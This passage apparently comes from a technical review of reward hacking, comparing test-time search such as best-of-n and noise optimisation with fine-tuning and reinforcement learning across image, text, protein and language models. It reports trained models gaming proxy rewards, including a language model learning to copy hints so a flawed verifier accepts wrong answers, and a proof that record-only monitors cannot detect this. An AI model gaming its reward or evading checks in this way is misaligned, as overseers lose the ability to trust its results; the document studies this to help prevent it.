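| Aesthetic: NPO | 6.54 | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Small files: base model | −0.515 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Small files: FAV-B | −0.367 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Small files: Flow-GRPO | −0.111 | −2.00 | 0.11 |
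| Small files: NPO | −0.185 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Flow-GRPO raised the Aesthetic score more than NPO did, so it had more opportunity to hack it. To check whether this explained the difference, Shin and colleagues varied the strength of both methods' penalties, over a thousandfold range for Flow-GRPO. NPO gave a better combination of reward and quality across these settings. This is stronger evidence for freezing the generator than HyperNoise's GenEval scores, because here the fine-tuned model had a KL penalty too.

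The weights alone may still not explain the difference. Few-step generators don't add the randomness Flow-GRPO needs, so Shin and colleagues added noise after each sampling step during training and removed it for the tests. Flow-GRPO therefore learned under conditions the generator wasn't built for, and with one-step sampling it barely raised the Aesthetic score. A fine-tuning method designed for these generators might do better.

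The file-size results also show the limits of freezing the model. NPO cut the average file size by 64%, but ImageReward fell by two-thirds and the perceptual distance between images halved. Some noise inputs make the frozen model produce plain, repetitive pictures, and NPO learned to find them.

### When text and proteins collapse

The text experiments used ELF, a language generator that turns noise into 1,024 tokens in four steps. The reward was a classifier's estimated probability that the text was about a given topic. In the protein experiments, the generator produced backbones, the three-dimensional chains that determine a protein's shape. The reward favoured a mixture of structural elements, with extra weight on flat regions called beta sheets.

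A protein backbone is useful only if some sequence of amino acids will fold into it. To test this, Shin and colleagues had one program design eight sequences for each backbone and another predict how they would fold. They counted a backbone as designable if at least one predicted structure came within 2 ångströms of it.

| Method | Science topic | Text entropy | Protein reward | Designable backbones | Similarity between backbones |
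|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.13 | 5.11 | −0.86 | 44% | 0.35 |
| FAV-B | 0.47 | 0.18 | −0.70 | 13% | 0.33 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0% | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.94 | 5.14 | 0.81 | 30% | 0.57 |

Text entropy measures the variety of words within a sample and is close to zero when a text repeats the same token. By the end of training, some of Flow-GRPO's "science" texts consisted of 1,024 full stops. The classifier scored these collapsed texts higher than ordinary writing on mixed subjects. NPO's texts had a much higher topic score and normal entropy, so weaker optimisation can't explain why they were better.

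NPO's texts may still exploit the classifier more subtly. One of its late samples on science is mostly about journals, funding bodies and a made-up department of NASA. A topic classifier would probably score such phrases highly whether or not the passage made sense. The two measures that Shin and colleagues used, entropy and perplexity, might not detect this. The base model's texts were hardly coherent either, so human judges would have to decide whether NPO made them worse.

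The protein results show why a single held-out measure is not enough. Flow-GRPO's designability was zero in all five runs, but its backbones were the least similar to each other, so it would have looked like the best method if only diversity had been measured. On average, 30% of NPO's backbones were designable, but its backbones were much more alike than the base model's. Its designability also had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between runs, so some runs preserved quality and others lost most of it.

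### NPO against test-time search

NPO and the searches in the same paper all use frozen generators, so comparing them could isolate the effect of amortisation. But for the searches, Shin and colleagues report only the target reward and the computation needed to run them, not ImageReward, text entropy or designability.

The missing measurements would have been especially useful on SD-Turbo, where the methods raised the Aesthetic score from the base model's 6.09 to almost the same level: 6.46 for NPO, 6.50 for ZeNO, 6.52 for ReNO and 6.57 for best-of-32. With the generator, reward and level of optimisation nearly equal, a difference in ImageReward between NPO and ReNO would have been good evidence on whether per-sample search hacks the reward more. Someone could still measure this difference by rescoring the same images.

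An amortised method can raise the target reward much further than a practical search does, even when both are limited to the same frozen generator, because training builds on earlier successes. On proteins, NPO reached 0.81, while best-of-256 reached −0.29 and ZeNO −0.73. But on the science topic, where good outputs were easier to find by chance, best-of-64 reached 0.96 and slightly beat NPO.

### HyperAlign's weights for each input

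HyperAlign, the method that Xie and colleagues developed, doesn't fit neatly into either column of the first table. A trained network h reads the prompt c, the partly denoised image x_t and the step t, and outputs a set of LoRA weights:

Δθ_t = h(x_t, c, t).

The program adds these weights to the generator for that step. The stored original weights don't change, but a modified generator makes the image, and the modification differs between prompts and steps. HyperAlign is amortised because it runs no search when a user makes a request. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it can use different generator weights for different prompts.

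Xie and colleagues tested three versions. HyperAlign-S computes new weights at every step, HyperAlign-P at a few key steps, and HyperAlign-I only at the start. The network trains jointly on a loss that raises the reward of the estimated finished image and on the ordinary diffusion training loss, applied to images that people preferred. The researchers varied both losses on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using preferred images from Pick-a-Pic or from HPD, the dataset behind HPSv2.

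| Training | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.2500 | 20.66 | 0.2745 | 0.11 |
| HPSv2 reward only | 0.3128 | 20.43 | 0.2496 | 0.76 |
| HPSv2 reward and Pick-a-Pic images | 0.2957 | 22.01 | 0.2851 | 0.77 |
| Pick-a-Pic images only | 0.2743 | 20.88 | 0.2745 | 0.56 |
| PickScore reward only | 0.2796 | 21.45 | 0.2498 | 0.65 |
| PickScore reward and HPD images | 0.2837 | 21.45 | 0.2734 | 0.63 |

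When trained only on HPSv2, HyperAlign raised the HPSv2 score by 0.063, but its CLIP score fell well below the base model's and its PickScore fell slightly. Adapting the weights to each prompt evidently doesn't prevent hacking. When Xie and colleagues also trained it on the Pick-a-Pic images, HyperAlign kept 73% of the HPSv2 gain, and its CLIP score rose above the base model's.

Some of that recovery could come from optimising HPSv2 less, but less optimisation can't explain the PickScore results, because those runs reached the same PickScore, 21.45, with and without the HPD images. At that score, CLIP was 0.2498 without the images and 0.2734 with them, close to the base model's 0.2745. The images therefore prevented nearly all of the loss in prompt-matching without lowering the target reward, although ImageReward was slightly lower with them. As in the FlowDPO experiments, good examples restrained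 the model in a way that the reward alone did not.

HyperAlign also gives some evidence against the idea that frozen weights are always safer. Xie and colleagues adapted it to one-step generation with SD-Turbo and compared it with HyperNoise. HyperAlign scored higher on both HPSv2 (0.327 against 0.311) and CLIP (0.260 against 0.255). It got more reward with less apparent hacking, even though it changes the generator and HyperNoise doesn't. However, the two methods have different penalties, and HyperAlign's developers ran the test.

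HyperAlign-S, the version that changed the weights most often, did not hack more either. On FLUX, it reached an HPSv2 score of 0.361 and a CLIP score of 0.260, compared with 0.353 and 0.251 for HyperAlign-I. DanceGRPO, which uses one set of weights for all prompts and steps, had almost the same HPSv2 score as HyperAlign-I but a CLIP score of only 0.234. The methods that could adapt more to the input therefore matched the prompt better, although DanceGRPO also lacked preferred images as a constraint.

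### Training on what a search finds

DAV, from Lee and colleagues, permanently changes the generator's weights but uses a search to determine how. The search works much like DAS and also gives the reward less influence in the early, noisy steps.

Training on the denoising paths that the search selects minimises

KL(p_search‖p_θ),

where p_search is the distribution of paths from the search and p_θ is the model's own. This is a forward KL, with the search's results in place of real images, so it should help to preserve variety. Nothing in DRaFT's update does that.

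This helps to explain why DAV kept its ImageReward score on Stable Diffusion v1.5 while DRaFT lost most of its own, even though DAV reached a higher Aesthetic score. Both methods changed the weights, but DAV's training signal came from a search that was already restrained. DAV still lost some diversity, so the loss function doesn't completely preserve variety.

Lee and colleagues also tested which parts of the cycle DAV needs. One variant always searched with the original model instead of the updated one. Another skipped the search and gave more weight to the model's own high-scoring samples. Neither raised the Aesthetic score as much as DAV did. The first variant should hack least, since it can't find new loopholes from round to round, but DAV's large gains come from repeating the cycle.

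Lee and colleagues also used DAV to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. The reward was a neural network's prediction of that activity. They took unusual care with the held-out reward, training two such networks on separate parts of the data, optimising against one and using the other only for evaluation. A third network, trained independently, predicted whether the DNA would be accessible in a real cell.

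DAV balanced predicted activity and diversity better than DDPO and two fine-tuning methods designed for sequences. Its designs also had short letter patterns closer to those of the most active natural enhancers. Running the search again with the trained model raised predicted activity further while maintaining diversity and naturalness, much as it had for images. The two activity predictors share a design, so they may share errors, and only laboratory tests could show whether the sequences work.

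## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in language models

Most language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a search has no starting noise to adjust. The usual search is best-of-n, and the usual way to train the weights is reinforcement learning, with PPO or with GRPO, the group-based method that Flow-GRPO builds on. In practice, best-of-n tends to lead to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning, mostly because raising the reward further soon takes too much compute.

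### Why best-of-n runs out of pressure

The KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model has a simple upper limit. To derive it, arrange every answer the base model could give to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and give each answer a segment as long as its probability. Sampling from the base model is then the same as picking a random point on the line. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the one furthest to the right, u. All n points fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winning point has density n·u^(n−1), while a single random point has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two:

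KL = log n + (n − 1)·E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because E[log u] is −1/n for the winning point. The answer depends only on which segment the point lands in, so by the data processing inequality the KL between the answers themselves cannot be larger. It comes close to the limit when every single answer is very improbable, as with long texts, and stays far below it when the model nearly always writes the same thing.

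| n | Limit on KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 |

In best-of-n, each further nat of KL divergence requires about e, or 2.7, times as many samples. Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

A limit on KL also limits how far average quality can fall. If the quality of the base model's answers follows a normal curve with standard deviation σ, a method that moves K nats from the base model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this inequality to limit gains, but the same argument works for losses. Best-of-16 can therefore lower average quality by at most 1.9 standard deviations, and best-of-1,000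 by at most 3.4. These limits are less reassuring if the base model occasionally writes something disastrous, far outside the normal curve.

### The first controlled comparison

Gao and colleagues started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters that followed instructions. The gold reward model, which stood in for people, had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and most PPO runs had no KL penalty. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

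R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Broadly, α measures how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, also predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the base level at about 7.4 times the KL. Best-of-n therefore looks more prone to hacking when pressure is measured by KL, but losing its whole gain can take an impractical amount of sampling. If its gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, it returns to the base level at 16 nats, or about 24 million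 samples for every answer. A long training run, by contrast, can easily pass its own peak.

Most of the difference in reward hacking between best-of-n and reinforcement learning disappears when proxy reward is the measure of optimisation pressure. Proxy reward is the better measure here, so the two methods seem about equally prone to reward hacking at the same pressure.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal curves, then a rise of one point in the proxy brings an average rise of

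Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise))

in the gold score. With equal variances this is half a point. Noise therefore makes the proxy promise too much, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as answers so long that further length no longer improves them. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which fits this explanation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

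A larger policy did not hack more. The 6-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger model had less to gain because its answers were better to begin with.

At a given KL, the penalty used by Gao and colleagues raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so its effect was like stopping early. Flow-GRPO's penalty preserved image quality at the same reward, which seems to contradict this result, but the two findings are partly compatible because one compares runs at equal KL and the other at equal reward. If the gold score depends only on KL, a penalised run that reaches the same proxy score with less KL will have the higher gold score once both runs are past the gold score's peak. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may be sensitive to the training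 settings.

### What later comparisons add

Developers have since tried better reward models, including ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. An ensemble changes only the reward, so developers can use one with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula with log d fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Over-optimisation is therefore not limited to PPO. Correcting for answer length did not reduce it and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, which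 fits the earlier guess that a small adapter on an image model can learn only crude tricks.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, a developer has M comparisons and may move K nats from the base model. No method can then raise the average true reward by more than

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Beyond K = log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the data contain too little information about which responses are best. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that point comes at 8.7 nats, about the KL of best-of-16,000.

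The reward model in the proof gives an average score to any response that the comparisons don't cover, so optimising it too hard wastes effort but does no harm. Real reward models can give such responses scores that are too high.

To test the formula, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses and applied either best-of-n or the reward-tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting the same responses. The best gold reward grew in line with √log M under both methods. This relation explained 99.2% of the variation for best-of-n and 99.1% for tilting with the smallest proxy, and 97.2% and 97.0% with the largest. The growth is slow, since √log M rises by only 40% as M increases from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

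Best-of-n and the ideal solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning therefore seem to depend on the reward model's data in much the same way. But Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy, and both methods could only choose among responses the base model had already written, whereas real reinforcement learning can build on earlier rounds.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared beam search with reinforcement learning on the same proxy, the base model's own log-probability for an answer. They chose this proxy on the theory that a model's most confident answers tend to be right. The beam search kept the four most probable partial answers as it wrote, and the reinforcement learning used the log-probability as its reward, with no KL penalty. They measured true quality by the share of mathematics problems solved.

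| Method | Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| Beam search | 69.2% | 44.8% | 30.0% |
| Trained on the proxy, best checkpoint | 63.5% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| Trained on the proxy, last checkpoint | 19.6% | 1.9% | 12.0% |
| Trained on correct answers, last checkpoint | 66.9% | 51.5% | 40.9% |

Training on the proxy eventually ruined all three models' performance, while beam search never did. The reward was flawed because each additional token lowers the log-probability of the whole answer, so very short answers score best, and the trained models learned to write them. When Mittal and colleagues scored every response over the same fixed length, the last Qwen2.5 checkpoint solved 60.0% of the problems instead of 19.6%. Training on correct answers was stable, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause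 the failure.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the success of beam search to its limited compute, which prevents it from fully optimising the proxy. Weak image searches look safe for the same reason. Their comparison shows how much further training can push a bad reward than search can. It is weaker evidence about which method does more harm per unit of reward, because it does not match the two at equal proxy reward. Training also did better than the search on AIME when it stopped in time. The proxy was not a learned model of human preferences, whose errors may be harder to find than a bias towards short answers.

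### Why quality rises and then falls

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain the rise and fall of true reward under best-of-n by the winner's curse. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reward model has often overrated the answer it scores highest, and this becomes more likely as n grows.

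Their main simplifying assumption is that the proxy rewards of the base model's answers are uniform between 0 and 1. This costs little, since best-of-n uses only the ranking, and replacing each reward by its quantile leaves the ranking unchanged. If q(u) is the average true quality of answers at quantile u, the average quality under best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫ q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

Suppose q(u) = u − u⁹⁹. Quality then rises with the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The integral gives

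f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

Average quality is 0.49 with one sample, peaks at 0.82 with ten, returns to 0.49 with 100 and falls to 0.09 with 1,000. The reward model is a good guide to 95% of the base model's answers, but with enough samples, the selected answer almost always comes from the other 5%.

Under the heading "inevitability of reward hacking", Khalaf and colleagues prove that f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Despite the heading, the theorem allows quality to keep improving forever. It also allows quality to fall from the start, or to fall and then recover.

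The theorem as stated covers any bounded true reward, which seems too general. Suppose quality is 1 for answers between the 30th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Then

f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which rises from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.72 at n = 2, falls to 0.05 at n = 50 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The conclusion does hold if q(u) changes direction at most once. That is plausible for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

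If quality has a single peak, a developer can look for it. HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, takes a set of answers with both proxy and true rewards and finds the n at which average quality is highest. At that point

E[q(u)·(1/n + log u)] = 0,

where the average is over the answers that best-of-n returns. The difficulty lies in getting the true rewards. Whether best-of-1,000 is safe depends mostly on the top 0.1% of answers, and a random sample of 1,000 labelled answers would contain about one of them.

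HedgeTune also works for two gentler forms of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks among the n candidates at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their rewards. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the best. When rewards are uniform, its KL is within 0.007 nats of that of the reward-tilted distribution with the same average reward. A developer can therefore sample almost exactly from this distribution, which is the target of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, without any training, and should then see almost exactly the same reward hacking.

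This equivalence applies to quantiles, not to raw scores. If a reward model gives an extremely high score to one kind of bad answer, best-of-n is no more likely to select that answer than if it had narrowly outscored the others. But the extreme score makes reinforcement learning on raw scores push the model much more strongly towards producing that answer, unless the developer caps or rescales the rewards.

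### Is a well-tuned best-of-n optimal?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any search could do with an imperfect reward model. They measure the reward model's error by its mean squared error on ordinary samples from the base model,

ε² = E[(r(x) − r*(x))²],

where r* is the true reward. They then compare the search with some better policy π* that it is trying to match. How hard this is depends on coverage,

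C = E[π*(x)/p_base(x)],

averaged over the better policy's answers. If π* always gives one ideal answer, and the base model gives that answer once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000. The name is slightly confusing, because a high value means that the base model covers the good answers badly.

They prove that every search algorithm has cases where its average true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With C = 1,000 and a typical error ε of 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.08 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. Drawing more samples can't remove it, because it comes from the reward model.

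The squared error also explains why a large n is dangerous. If the base model writes a worthless answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model gives it the top score of 1, this adds only 0.0001 to ε². But best-of-10,000 would return such an answer for most prompts, as with the rare visual flaw described earlier. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n suffers from this problem at large n. With a well-chosen n it can be optimal, but only if the ratio of an answer's probability under π* to its probability under the base model stays below a fixed limit for every answer. If this ratio is moderate on average but occasionally very large, best-of-n can fall short of what is possible.

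InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, penalises the average of p(x)/p_base(x) instead of the average of its logarithm, which is the KL penalty. An answer made 150 times as probable counts for about 5 in the KL average and about 150 in this one. The best distribution under the new penalty weights answers in proportion to how far their reward exceeds a threshold, whereas the reward-tilted distribution weights them exponentially. The method does this by drawing many answers and rejecting some at random, without changing the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off.

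Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-n and conclude that it is optimal when well tuned. Block worked on both papers, and their results are compatible because their assumptions differ. Sriraman and Block measure success by the win rate, the probability that an answer is better than one from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. Doubling every proxy reward changes the mean squared error but not the ordering, and best-of-n depends only on the ordering.

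| | Khalaf and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Average true reward | Win rate |
| Description of the reward model's errors | True quality at each proxy quantile | Mean squared error | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
| Best-of-n with the right n | Best point on its own curve | Optimal only under strict coverage | Optimal |
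| Best-of-n with n too large | Can hack | Hacks | Can hack |

Whether a search appears to improve answers can depend on the measure of success. Suppose ordinary answers are all worth about 90 points out of 100, and a search returns a slightly better answer 95% of the time and a worthless one 5% of the time. Its win rate is about 95%, but average quality has fallen by more than four points. Win rate suits a chatbot judged on which answer people prefer, while average quality is the better measure when a few terrible answers would do serious harm.

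When rewards are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant, and both papers find a tuned best-of-n optimal. Sriraman and Block add that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the pessimistic method, in quality or in the number of samples needed. They also prove that the pessimistic method can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their variant. Their variant also penalises answers that are improbable under the base model, and it does not get worse as n grows. Pessimism therefore seems most useful when a developer has no true labels for choosing n.

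These theories explain when to stop a search, but none compares search with a trained policy. Training can also benefit from pessimism. Huang and colleagues adapted their version from χPO, a training method that uses the same kind of penalty.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

Developers of reasoning models often replace the learned reward model with an automatic verifier, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. This reward can still be wrong, since code may pass the tests but fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when reinforcement learning continues against a verifier with a flaw that does not change.

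In their language-model experiment, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier digits wrong, so copying the hint would satisfy the verifier without solving the task. They first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% would be rejected by the verifier. Then they ran 20 rounds of GRPO. By the end, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

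Best-of-n would behave very differently here, because with a pass-or-fail reward it can only pick at random among the accepted answers. Correct answers and tricks therefore stay in the same ratio as in the base model. If the starting model reproduced its training mixture, best-of-4 would return an accepted answer 97% of the time and a correct one 49% of the time. A larger n would raise accuracy towards 50%.

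The reward-tilted distribution would do no harm either, because it multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The collapse under GRPO must therefore come from the training process, since maximising this reward alone does not favour tricks over correct answers. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, and copying a hint is presumably easier to learn than replacing every digit correctly.

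Moya and colleagues derive a condition for this in a simplified version of training, where the weights follow the exact gradient of the reward. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. Let h be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then h grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + h·‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

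The first term is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour tricks over correct answers. The second term is never negative and increases with h, so a model that already often uses a trick tends to be pulled further towards it.

In simulations with a simpler model, the outcome depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, it kept rising. The collapse in the language model therefore depended partly on the many tricks in its first training data. The task also made cheating unusually easy, and the language model had only 0.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that training can exploit a flaw that best-of-n could not, but it doesn't show how often this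 happens in practice.

Watching the reward during training does not reveal reward hacking. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. No monitor that uses only this record can therefore detect the hacking, and no regulariser is guaranteed to reduce it without also reducing correct answers.

Extra information about correctness helps. In one method, somebody audits some of the accepted answers, and each update then includes a correction that makes the tricks found in the audit less probable. The program removes the part of the correction that would slow the rise in acceptance. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. HedgeTune likewise needs true labels, because nobody can tell from the proxy reward alone where it is wrong.

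### Gradient search over hidden states

The nearest counterpart to noise optimisation in ordinary language models is gradient search over hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Text consists of separate tokens, which a program can't alter by small amounts, but it can alter hidden states that way. (The noise-driven text generator that NPO steered is an exception, since it has starting noise like an image model.)

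LatentSeek optimises states at the output end of the network, which the model then decodes into the opening tokens of its answer. GradCuit, from Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, works in the middle layers. The program adds a fixed phrase asking the model to think step by step, takes the hidden states for that phrase, and does the following:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. The same model judges whether its final answer is correct, and the program stops if the verdict is yes.
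3. If not, the program changes the hidden states in the direction that makes the rejected answer less probable.
4. The model writes a new answer, and the program repeats the cycle for up to ten updates.

The weights stay frozen, and nothing limits how far the hidden states can move. This is probably less risky than one might expect after DNO, because the gradient does not pass through the judge, so the search can't follow small details that would raise the judge's score. The search is also very short. On average the model wrote 2.4 answers per question, including the one before any update.

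Across five models, three benchmarks and two answer formats, GradCuit solved 64.5% of problems, against 57.9% for ordinary step-by-step answers and 62.1% for the best other method. Accuracy is independent of the model's own verdict, so it serves as a held-out measure, and the search improved it on balance. Much of the gain did not come from following the reward. In the 15 settings that used one of the two formats, average accuracy was 60.5% without the added phrase, 62.0% with it, 64.2% when the hidden states moved in random directions and 66.6% with the full method.

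Yu and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned model or report how often the judge accepted a wrong answer, so their results don't show whether searching leads to more hacking of the verdict than fine-tuning does. A longer search might garble the text, as in one LatentSeek example where the optimised text contained the phrase "that that" and the answer was still wrong. A useful experiment would train one copy of the model on its own verdicts and run the search on another, then compare their accuracy at the same acceptance rate. The search would need hundreds of updates, because ten are too few to show whether the hidden states drift as unconstrained noise does in image models.
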